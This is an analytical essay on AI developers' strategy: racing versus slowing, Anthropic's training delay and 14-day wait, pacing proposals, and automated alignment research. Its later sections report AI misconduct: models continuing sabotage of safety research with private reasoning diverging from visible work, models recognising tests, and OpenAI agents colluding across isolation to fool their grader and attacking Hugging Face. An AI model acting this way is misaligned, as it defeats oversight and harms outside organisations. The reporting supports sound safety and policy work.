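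Clearer evidence would come from a decision in which safety and revenue conflicted. A company might release a model against the advice of its safety staff because a competitor had just released one, or shorten its tests whenever it fell behind. The founders might overrule the trust on a question of safety. Evidence for the other side would be a company that gave up a large contract, or accepted falling months behind its competitors, because it had doubts about a model. Anthropic's six-week delay in starting to train its next frontier model counts a little in its favour, although outsiders cannot tell how much the company gave up by waiting. Most such decisions are made in private, but outside evaluators working inside the company could see more of them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to accept such evaluators even if its competitors do not.

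### Making building look acceptable

A company can do harm through its reputation even if it does nothing wrong itself. A respected company that builds AI while working on safety implies that people can make enough progress on safety for building to continue, which Shapira calls "tractability washing". *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees were genuinely worried. He still thought the company was arguably the worst offender, because if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI".

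*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* makes the related charge that companies engage in "align-washing", using their alignment work to look responsible and avoid stricter rules. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, told Shapira in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers* that nobody can be serious about safety and work at Anthropic.

The permission that a safety-focused developer gives others probably matters more to people who have doubts than to competitors, most of which never needed it. DeepMind and OpenAI were building advanced AI before Anthropic existed. But an engineer who would refuse to work for a reckless company may join a careful one, and a lawmaker may put off strict rules because somebody responsible seems to be in charge. Holden Karnofsky claims that Anthropic attracts people who care about safety, which would help the company but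 also fits Shapira's complaint.

An AI company's warnings about its own technology may persuade people who would ignore a campaigner, because the company could lose money by giving them, but its commercial interest also gives others a reason to disbelieve them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. But David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of using fear to win rules that favoured the company. Although Albergotti thinks Clark and Amodei are sincere, Sacks's accusation would have been much harder to make against people with nothing to sell.

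Shapira's opponent in the debate, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but needed a different approach to government, and that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. A company could follow that advice by saying publicly, with each model release, that it would prefer nobody to be allowed to build the next one. This would weaken the charge of tractability washing, although recruits and investors would still infer from the company's actions that building was worthwhile.

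### Standing in the way of a halt

Many critics want every company to stop, at least until alignment research catches up. A company outside the frontier can support a halt without losing much money. In a halt, Anthropic would still have to pay for much of the computing capacity it had ordered, and its shares would probably fall. Critics therefore expect it to resist a halt, and worry that it would be more persuasive than other companies because it takes the danger seriously. A complete stop looks extreme if the company most associated with safety tells a government that careful development can continue.

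*Anthropic and Dario's Dream* describes three camps in the debate: people who deny or ignore the danger, people who accept some danger but want gradual progress with better tests and interpretability, and people who want a stop or a pause. The essay places Anthropic closer to the first camp than to the third because it is pursuing superintelligence like the other companies. This classification leaves out a lot, since rules on testing could matter even if development continued. But the critics are right that a company in the gradual camp starts out opposed to a halt.

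The best evidence against them is Amodei's call for a slower frontier, made only two months before the listing. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). His call may be more persuasive to competitors and governments because his company would lose revenue from a slowdown. But Anthropic would not have to give up its position, because a slowdown for everyone leaves the leaders in front.

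Coxon is also hopeful about coordination. He thought agreements on pace between American companies had become more feasible because OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Preventing a global race might take more, and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he suggested temporarily banning some capability improvements. He and Amodei could support many of the same measures in the short run, but they would disagree more sharply if the extra year or two passed and alignment remained unsolved. Asking Anthropic to support a specific law that stopped its own next training run and set no date for restarting would be a more demanding test of its position.

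### Why many safety advocates did not fight the companies

In his 2022 essay, Alexander tried to explain why most people who feared AI did not treat AI companies the way environmental activists treat oil companies, even though one might expect them to if these criticisms are right. Part of the explanation was that people worried about AI safety had helped to found or fund DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two groups had friends, investors and employees in common.

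Alexander also thought that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the wrong ones. It would mostly affect companies whose people could feel ashamed, which at the time meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If their leaders slowed down or their staff resigned, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. Regulation could bind all American companies equally, but it would not bind China, and he thought an agreement with China would be very hard to reach.

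Turning against the companies also risked losing their cooperation. They paid for good safety teams, gave those teams access to the latest models, and might agree to temporary measures, such as a shared policy on publishing dangerous results. Open hostility could also turn ordinary AI researchers against safety just when the field needed to recruit them. Alexander considered the case for turning against the companies "pretty slim".

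His reasoning is stronger as advice about existing companies than as a defence of starting new ones. He thought that OpenAI had probably started a race with DeepMind, and that Anthropic would probably do the same eventually. If advocates always spare the most careful company because the next one is worse, they never reach a point where they can object to another careful company being started.

### Which arguments need a high ceiling

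The argument that safety work cannot offset advances in capability depends mostly on a high ceiling, because it concerns losing control of superhuman systems. If progress stops below the danger threshold, unsolved alignment would lead to unreliable products and some serious accidents, and ordinary safety work could well offset the harm. If the ceiling is low but above the threshold, the main danger might be criminals or governments misusing systems that obey them perfectly, which solving alignment would not prevent.

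AI developers face commercial pressure whether the capability ceiling is low or high. Google, for example, got into trouble over privacy without having superhuman AI. The pressure could be worse under a low ceiling, because Anthropic would still have to pay for computing while competitors offered equally good models. A high ceiling creates a different temptation, because the company that gets ahead might gain far more than any normal business could.

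A respected company can also make building AI look acceptable whether or not progress continues, but this does much less harm if it only encourages more companies to make limited products. Similarly, a company would have financial reasons to oppose a halt or other strict limits under any ceiling, but blocking them would be catastrophic only if somebody could then build a system above the danger threshold.

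Alexander's reason for not criticizing the careful companies also depends on the ceiling. He feared handing the lead to Facebook because the first superintelligence might be the one that mattered. If neither Facebook nor the careful companies could get far beyond the present level, it would matter much less if Facebook came first, and advocates would have less reason to hold back their criticism of the careful companies.

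## The case for staying close behind, or for using a lead to slow down

A safety-focused developer could stay in the field but deliberately keep a little behind the best models, close enough to study dangerous capabilities, attract recruits and influence lawmakers. Or it could take the lead when it can and use the extra time to proceed more cautiously.

### Staying close behind

The case for this position rests on Mowshowitz's point that a company doesn't have to be first to run a race to the top.

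In October 2026, Amodei replied on X to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic. He wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, according to the text Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. A month later, in Part 2, Amodei wrote only that these forces don't work "quite as powerfully" for a company that isn't leading. Both statements can be true if most of the influence comes from being at the frontier and only a little from leading it. That would support Mowshowitz's position, because the second-best company is still at the frontier.

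One of Calvin's complaints was about a comment he attributed to Anthropic, that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this one better.

A company that wants to stay just behind the leader has to know how capable the leader's models are, which is difficult when competitors keep their best models to themselves. Anthropic had a new class of models for months in 2026 before it offered them to the public, so a competitor that judged the frontier by public releases would have underestimated it. Karnofsky's old rule, never to release anything more advanced than other labs have released, is easier to follow, but a company could obey it and still build the world's most capable model for its own use.

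Staying behind also means another developer reaches the danger threshold first. In the earlier invented example of five developers, one careful company lowered the total risk from 10% to 9% because it had a one-in-five chance of being first. If it always lets another company go first, that reduction is lost. Staying behind is then safer than competing only if it makes the other four slow down or take more care, enough to bring their own risk below 9%.

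### How much time a lead can buy

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, uses "burning a lead" to describe a developer that is far enough ahead to slow down on its own and spend more time on safety without falling behind. He distinguishes this from "dropping out of the race", which means slowing or stopping even though others will overtake. A company might drop out because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, or because it wants to act as it hopes everyone in its position would. It could still publish safety research and put more of its resources into it.

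A developer that uses its lead to slow down gains only as much time as the lead contains. Suppose one developer is three months, or 13 weeks, ahead of the next. If nobody delays, the leader crosses the danger threshold in week 0 and the follower in week 13.

| Who stops work, and for how long | Leader crosses | Follower crosses | Leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 0 | Week 13 | 13 weeks ahead |
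| Leader, 6 weeks | Week 6 | Week 13 | 7 weeks ahead |
| Leader, 13 weeks | Week 13 | Week 13 | Level |
| Leader, 26 weeks | Week 26 | Week 13 | 13 weeks behind |
| Both, 13 weeks | Week 13 | Week 26 | 13 weeks ahead |

A six-week stop uses about half of the lead, and a 90-day stop uses all of it. If the leader stops for half a year, the follower builds the first dangerous system in week 13. If both stop for 13 weeks, the leader keeps its whole lead and the second dangerous system arrives later too.

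Real leads may be no longer than this. Amodei estimates that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Carlsmith also points out that a lead may be short because everyone is racing, some of them to gain a lead they can use to slow down. Racing to the front in order to slow down later may therefore use up some of the time that slowing down is meant to provide.

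### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic's clearest example of caution while in the lead is its release of Claude Mythos. The company had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners for cyberdefence until June, when it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks and made them generally available. Amodei defended this record in his reply to Calvin, which Constantin (2026) covered in *I take responsibility*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that many companies had used the time to secure their systems before models with such abilities became widely available.

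The lead made this possible. If a competitor had released an equally capable model in March, Anthropic could have protected very little by waiting until June. The protection was still incomplete. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see.

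Anthropic gave up sales but did not have to give up progress, because a company can keep using a model internally while customers wait, including for research on the next model. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* likewise does not count a delayed release as pacing, since capabilities keep growing. Holding back a model protects people against criminals who would misuse it, but it does much less against a model that might escape its developer's control, because the developer is already running it.

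### Delaying the next training run

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to any incident and could last longer if the company's safety work had not advanced far enough by January.

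The company had already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now transferring more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capabilities leads. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it has set up restricted computing clusters to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. It is also replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help. These measures seem more informative than the six-week delay, because a company that moves experienced capabilities researchers to other work may keep progressing more slowly after training starts.

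The delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

It's also unclear whether Anthropic had a lead it could use to slow down, since OpenAI soon matched Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index. If the companies' unreleased models are equally close, Anthropic is accepting a risk of falling behind, which is a mild form of what Carlsmith calls dropping out. One reader who replied to StanislavKrym thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, neither company gained on the other. But the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin.

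Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to the Associated Press report in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is weak evidence of what the delay cost, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and investors had known about a delay since October. Tech Trenches quotes the prospectus filed on 26 October, in which Anthropic disclosed that it had "recently" delayed pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month".

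### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. It can use the model for alignment, security and safety work immediately. Amodei calls this rule an experiment and says the wait may grow longer.

The rule costs much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers carry on with the previous model. If research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of w days sets the company back by

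time lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

If the new model makes research 10% faster, s is 1.1 and a 14-day wait sets research back by little more than a day. If it makes research three times as fast, the same wait sets it back by more than nine days. METR attributed much of the recent near-doubling of Anthropic's pace to help from AI. Each new model therefore presumably speeds up research by much less than a factor of two, so the rule currently delays Anthropic by less than a week per model. The rule may matter more as a habit that Anthropic could extend once AI does most of the research.

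### Can outsiders check any of this?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A reader who replied to StanislavKrym suggested that the delay could be real but make no difference, because Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would be using its computers for the later stages of their training anyway.

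There is some reason to believe that Anthropic did delay. Tech Trenches itself accepts that the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause after such a public announcement. But neither argument establishes how long Anthropic would otherwise have taken, which outsiders need to know to judge how much of a lead it gave up.

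The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety and which as capability, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or publishing a record of which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could address much of this criticism by giving an evaluator its training schedule in advance and letting the evaluator report any change. Amodei concedes in Part 2 that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

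### Making every company wait

Amodei wants Congress to extend the 14 days to a wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company. By the formula above, a 90-day wait would set a company back about eight days if its new model made research 10% faster, and 60 days if it made research three times as fast. The delay would approach the full 90 days, and use up a three-month lead, only if the new model did nearly all the research.

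Imposing the same wait on every company would leave their relative positions unchanged, at least if they all depended equally on AI. In practice, the company whose models help its researchers most would lose the most time. Tech Trenches points out that the testing and oversight Amodei wants alongside the wait would burden a small company trying to reach the frontier more than one that has just raised $81 billion.

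In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposed several stronger rules in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its plan would start with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, enforced, for example, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies would keep earning money but could not train anything new.

After that, the government could let training resume within limits. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. Safety research often improves capability too, and a regulator would struggle to separate them. The proposal would therefore make companies publish the code and results of work done with the safety portion, with a few exceptions. A company that used that portion for capability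 research would then pay for all of the work and share the benefit with its competitors.

Alternatively, a much longer version of Amodei's wait would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a new model before the developer could use it to build a better one. The rule would slow companies a lot if each model greatly speeds up work on the next, but only a little if progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model would then be nearly as good as the newest. AI Futures Project therefore hopes that people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself might accept the rule, since they should expect it to have little effect.

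AI Futures Project would ideally have the government limit each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate this risk, and the limit might be 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 40% over a year and a half. The group admits that this is enormous by the standards for aircraft, but its illustrative estimate for development at full speed is 75%. Unlike a simple speed limit, a risk limit would reward a company for choosing a safer design or withdrawing a misaligned model. But it would depend on assessors who can judge an unprecedented risk and resist pressure from the companies.

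### Rivals outside the rules

American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead. If Chinese companies kept up their pace, a 90-day stop by every American company would use up between a quarter and half of that lead.

Chinese companies might not catch up if American developers slowed down. AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. ChinaTalk compares them to cyclists who save effort by riding behind the leader. It estimates that China is about six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. It concludes that if the United States limited computing power or AI's use in research, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. Delaying releases might preserve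 the lead, since Chinese companies would also wait longer for new models to copy.

These estimates make a limited slowdown by the United States alone look feasible. They give less support to an indefinite slowdown, because followers have less to copy as they catch up and would eventually have to make progress themselves.

### Restraint by one and by many

Like Karnofsky, Carlsmith doubts that the AI race has to be a prisoner's dilemma, but his reason is more hopeful. He thinks the comparison can make coordination look harder than it is. In his example of two countries, the chance of extinction is 50% if yours builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

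Suppose a surviving world is worth 1 if your country shapes it, 0.5 if the rival does, and 0.75 if both do, while extinction is worth 0. (These values are invented.) If the rival rushes, you get 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by rushing and winning, but only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by letting the rival win. If the rival holds back, you still get 0.5 by rushing, but 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by holding back too. Your best choice is therefore whatever you expect the rival to do, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma racing is better either way. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate.

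In a stag hunt, a credible sign that one side will hold back can change what the other does. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore matter more as a signal than as extra time, but the signal is weak if competitors can't verify it. It also can't persuade a competitor that doesn't believe in the danger. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a competitor might race regardless and not want an agreement, which is close to Karnofsky's view of the field.

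A law would bind that competitor too. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about domestic regulation, because governments exist partly to solve problems that private companies can't solve separately. He would require developers to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and would make it illegal for them to proceed until a neutral third party had certified the case. He is less confident about international limits, which could concentrate power over AI in very few hands or give an advantage to authoritarian governments that didn't comply.

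### When to use the time

AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most useful late in AI development, when mistakes are most dangerous and more capable models can help with alignment. If the ceiling is high, a leader therefore has a reason to save its lead until its models are close to the danger threshold, but it may then keep finding reasons to put off slowing down. Staying close behind is also riskier with a high ceiling, because a three-month gap could become too large to close if the leader's models speed up its research.

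If AI capability has a low ceiling, a leader gains little by saving its lead for later, since other developers will catch up anyway. If models can become dangerous before they reach that ceiling, the leader would do better to use its lead as Anthropic did with Mythos, holding back a dangerous model while defenders repair their systems. A company in second place could give defenders less time, but it would lose little else by being second, because it would soon have equally capable models.

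## Whether safety research needs the newest models

How much a company loses by being a few months behind depends partly on what its safety researchers cannot learn from slightly older models. In its four reasons for building large models, Anthropic treats safety research as one activity, but different kinds of safety research have different requirements. Researchers can do some of it with any reasonably capable model, while other work needs a model near the frontier or the newest model itself. The most demanding work needs access to a developer's training process and records of how the developer uses its models internally.

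A project may also involve two models, one that the researchers study and one that helps them do the research, and only one of them may need to be advanced.

### Work that any capable model allows

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In October 2026, it published a study of whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by filtering the most hazardous material out of their training data. The filtering was effective and selective, but further training might undo it. A frontier chatbot would have been the wrong subject because the study was about specialised biological models.

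### Automated alignment researchers

A strong model can also do research on weak ones. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures in small open-weight models with at most about seven billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

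For each failure, four AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submitted it to a separate program for scoring. The agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code. The rules forbade them to train on test questions or copy answers from a stronger model.

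Each failure had three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve. On each one, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when progress is uneven. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks would score about 43%, while one that closed 90%, 90% and 0% would score zero. The program also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

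The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and chosen methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks mattered. When the researchers gave a team only one benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third.

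For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. For each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so probably included some luck. A more useful finding is that agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The agents may therefore need little guidance on problems with good benchmarks. Each agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

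### Could a weaker model have done the work?

Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model when the study came out in August. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5, but used it only to help judge how original the ideas were. The work therefore needed, at most, a model near the frontier.

Some evidence suggests that a slightly weaker model would have been enough. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model (158 against 156 on Epoch's index). Sonnet 5 could create training examples but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the early model's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

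That comparison probably favors Sonnet 5, which was working directly towards the test, while Anthropic's training had many other aims. The early version had also received some training relevant to alignment. Still, the result suggests that a model doing alignment research doesn't have to be stronger than the model it is aligning.

An older model did well on a different problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes. The task was to use a weak model to train a stronger one without losing too much of the stronger model's ability. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days, while human researchers recovered 23% in seven days.

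A weaker agent would presumably find worse methods, but one that only reached the middle of the ranking might still have delivered most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues took methods from different points in the ranking for two failures and tested the resulting models in longer simulated conversations, where a lower score was safer. On deception, a method near the bottom scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the top one 5.7. On hidden instructions, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. These results cover too few methods to be conclusive.

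None of these models was far behind the frontier. Opus 4.6 scored about 155 on Epoch's index in May, three points below Opus 4.8, which is less than three months of progress at 15 points a year. The open-weight model Kimi K3 scores nearly as high as Opus 4.8, so an outside group could perhaps run much the same study with it, using the code Chen and colleagues published. A direct test would be to give the same ten failures to models of several ages and see how old a model can be before the results get worse.

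An outside group could not have repeated the experiment on Opus 4.8, though. Only Anthropic had the unfinished version to train.

### What the newest models reveal

Automated researchers also need to know what to fix. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Researchers have to find these failures before agents can work on them, and they may not appear in an older model.

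AISI's pre-release tests of two Anthropic models illustrate the problem. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026), AISI gave early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with the older Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Across 297 scenarios, it found that none of the four models sabotaged safety research unprompted.

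AISI then gave each model a record of work in which sabotage had supposedly already begun. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. When Mythos Preview continued from a record that included reasoning about sabotage, its private reasoning was inconsistent with its visible work 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for the two older models.

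Nobody could have predicted from the older models that Mythos Preview would disguise its sabotage so much more often, or that Opus 4.7 would refuse to continue at all. Testing Opus 4.7 would not have revealed the problem with Mythos Preview either, so being near the frontier is not enough for this kind of work. In September, AISI found a similar change at OpenAI. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

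Tests can also stop working as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes an earlier round of testing in which no model could reliably tell AISI's simulated work from real use. In the April round, every model could when asked. AISI had changed its scenarios between the rounds, so better models may not fully explain the change. Researchers who had only older models might keep trusting a test that no longer worked on newer ones.

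AISI needed the newest models for this research, but it didn't need to build them.

### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Some questions concern what happens inside a developer before it releases a model. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigate on its premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in six days there.

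OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the others. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they worked together on ways to fool the program they expected to grade them. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grading worked. The agents recognised that this was unethical and outside their instructions but thought it would help their peers.

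The investigators learned this from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and from 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. They could not have learned it by questioning a public model, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the behaviour developed over several days as the agents influenced one another.

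But the investigators saw only what OpenAI chose to show them. For the first two of their three visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They could not search OpenAI's systems or query the research model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their account, though the investigators judged that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cuts they described.

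The investigation's largest omission was the cause of the behaviour. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. One researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances, which might explain much of the behaviour, but the investigators could not follow this up. OpenAI also withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. METR thinks a full investigation should trace bad behaviour to particular training runs if possible and check whether the remedies address it. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

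The investigation also depended on a frontier model. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved in the incident. The investigators noticed that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

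### Whether access can replace ownership

AISI's and METR's work shows that outsiders can discover important things about frontier models without owning one, which weakens the claim that a safety-focused group has to become a frontier developer to do such research. Early access seems nearly as good as ownership for studying how a finished model behaves, and an outside evaluator has less reason to play down a bad result.

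Outsiders can lose that access, however. People who spoke to the Financial Times said that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September, although it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI from its pre-release tests. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern within the British government. If Anthropic, which was founded to make AI safer, can refuse access, researchers can hardly count on other developers to grant it.

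Giving outsiders a dangerous model also creates risks. AISI disclosed that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cybersecurity tests. It later investigated a supply-chain attack by Claude Mythos 5. Each organisation that receives a model before release must be able to contain it.

Owning a model is more clearly an advantage when researchers want to change how it is trained or learn why training went wrong. Anthropic could give Sonnet 5 an unfinished Opus 4.8 to work on, while METR and Redwood could not examine the training of OpenAI's research model. But this advantage is limited to a developer's own models. Being at the frontier did not let Anthropic study the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and nobody outside OpenAI could have studied them without OpenAI's cooperation.

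Rules could therefore guarantee outsiders access to training records across companies, which no single careful company can do. AI Futures Project's proposal to give assessors the same access as employees would provide most of that access. Until such rules exist, a safety-focused developer can at least be sure that its own researchers will see one company's training from the inside.

### What a lag of a few months costs

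Researchers outside frontier developers who need to retrain a model or examine its internals mostly have to use open-weight models. Epoch AI estimated that between January and late May 2026 the best of these trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

More recent figures cover particular skills. The six-to-seven-month cybersecurity lag dates from October 2026, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding furniture assembly from photographs. AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Some of these gaps are longer than four months, but they don't show that the overall gap has grown.

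A lag in months translates into a lag in capability according to how fast the frontier is moving:

capability lag = points gained per year × months behind / 12

| Frontier's growth | Four months behind | Six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| None, once followers have caught up | 0 points | 0 points |
| 15 points a year | 5 points | 7.5 points |
| 29 points a year | 9.7 points | 14.5 points |
| 45 points a year | 15 points | 22.5 points |

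At 15 points a year, a four-month lag should mean a gap of 5 points, but Epoch measured 8. The discrepancy comes mostly from how Epoch decides when an open-weight model has caught up. It counts the model as caught up unless the closed model is clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in both scores. If catching up instead requires a higher estimated score, the lag is six months, or 7.5 points.

If five points on the index still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, a researcher's model that is four months behind the best one can manage tasks half as long. If progress were three times as fast, a model four months behind could manage tasks only an eighth as long. The best models would then be much more likely to have abilities, and ways of misbehaving, that the researcher's model lacked.

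The delay affects research differently if it needs only a certain level of capability. A group that needs an open-weight model good enough to run automated alignment research will wait four months after the frontier reaches that level, however fast progress is. But if progress is fast, the frontier will have moved another 15 points by then, and methods that work on the group's models may fail on those that companies are using. Chen and colleagues' tests on larger models are encouraging, but all those models were well behind the frontier.

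If capability stopped rising, followers would at first still be 5 or 8 points behind, but they would catch up over the following months, assuming they kept improving. Anyone could then study and retrain a model as capable as the best, and the cost of doing so would fall. Developers would keep one research advantage over outsiders, who would still have no automatic right to see how a company trained its models or what its agents did internally.

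The calculation does not apply to researchers who only need to ask a model questions, because they can pay to use the newest public model on the day it comes out. They lag behind the developer by the time between when the developer has the model and when they can use it. For Mythos-class models, this was about four months for most of the public.

### Safety methods that make better products

The critics' objection that safety work also speeds up capabilities applies to the automated researchers. A model that invents fewer facts and ignores hidden instructions is safer but also easier to sell. The tools that automate the research can be even more useful for improving capabilities than the methods they find. Another company could take the system that Chen and colleagues built, replace the tests of deception with tests of programming, and let the agents search for ways to improve those scores.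 TechCrunch's *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026) presented the study as an early look at AI systems training other AI systems.

The usual reply is that companies adopt safety methods when they are useful. Karnofsky wants careful companies to make safety cheap enough for their competitors to copy, and a competitor profits from adopting a method that also pleases customers. Companies that want agents to speed up capability research have reason to build such systems anyway, so publishing one may save them little time. Some safety research also has few commercial uses. For example, a developer can use AISI's sabotage tests to learn that a model is untrustworthy without making the model more capable.

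This reply is convincing for tests that detect misbehaviour and for methods that fix a narrow fault. It is weaker for systems that automate research. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because capability is easier to measure and some alignment failures may appear only after days of work. If so, the same automated system would speed up capability research more than safety research. A developer could publish the training methods its agents discover and keep the system that found them private, but other researchers would find it harder to check the results or do similar work.

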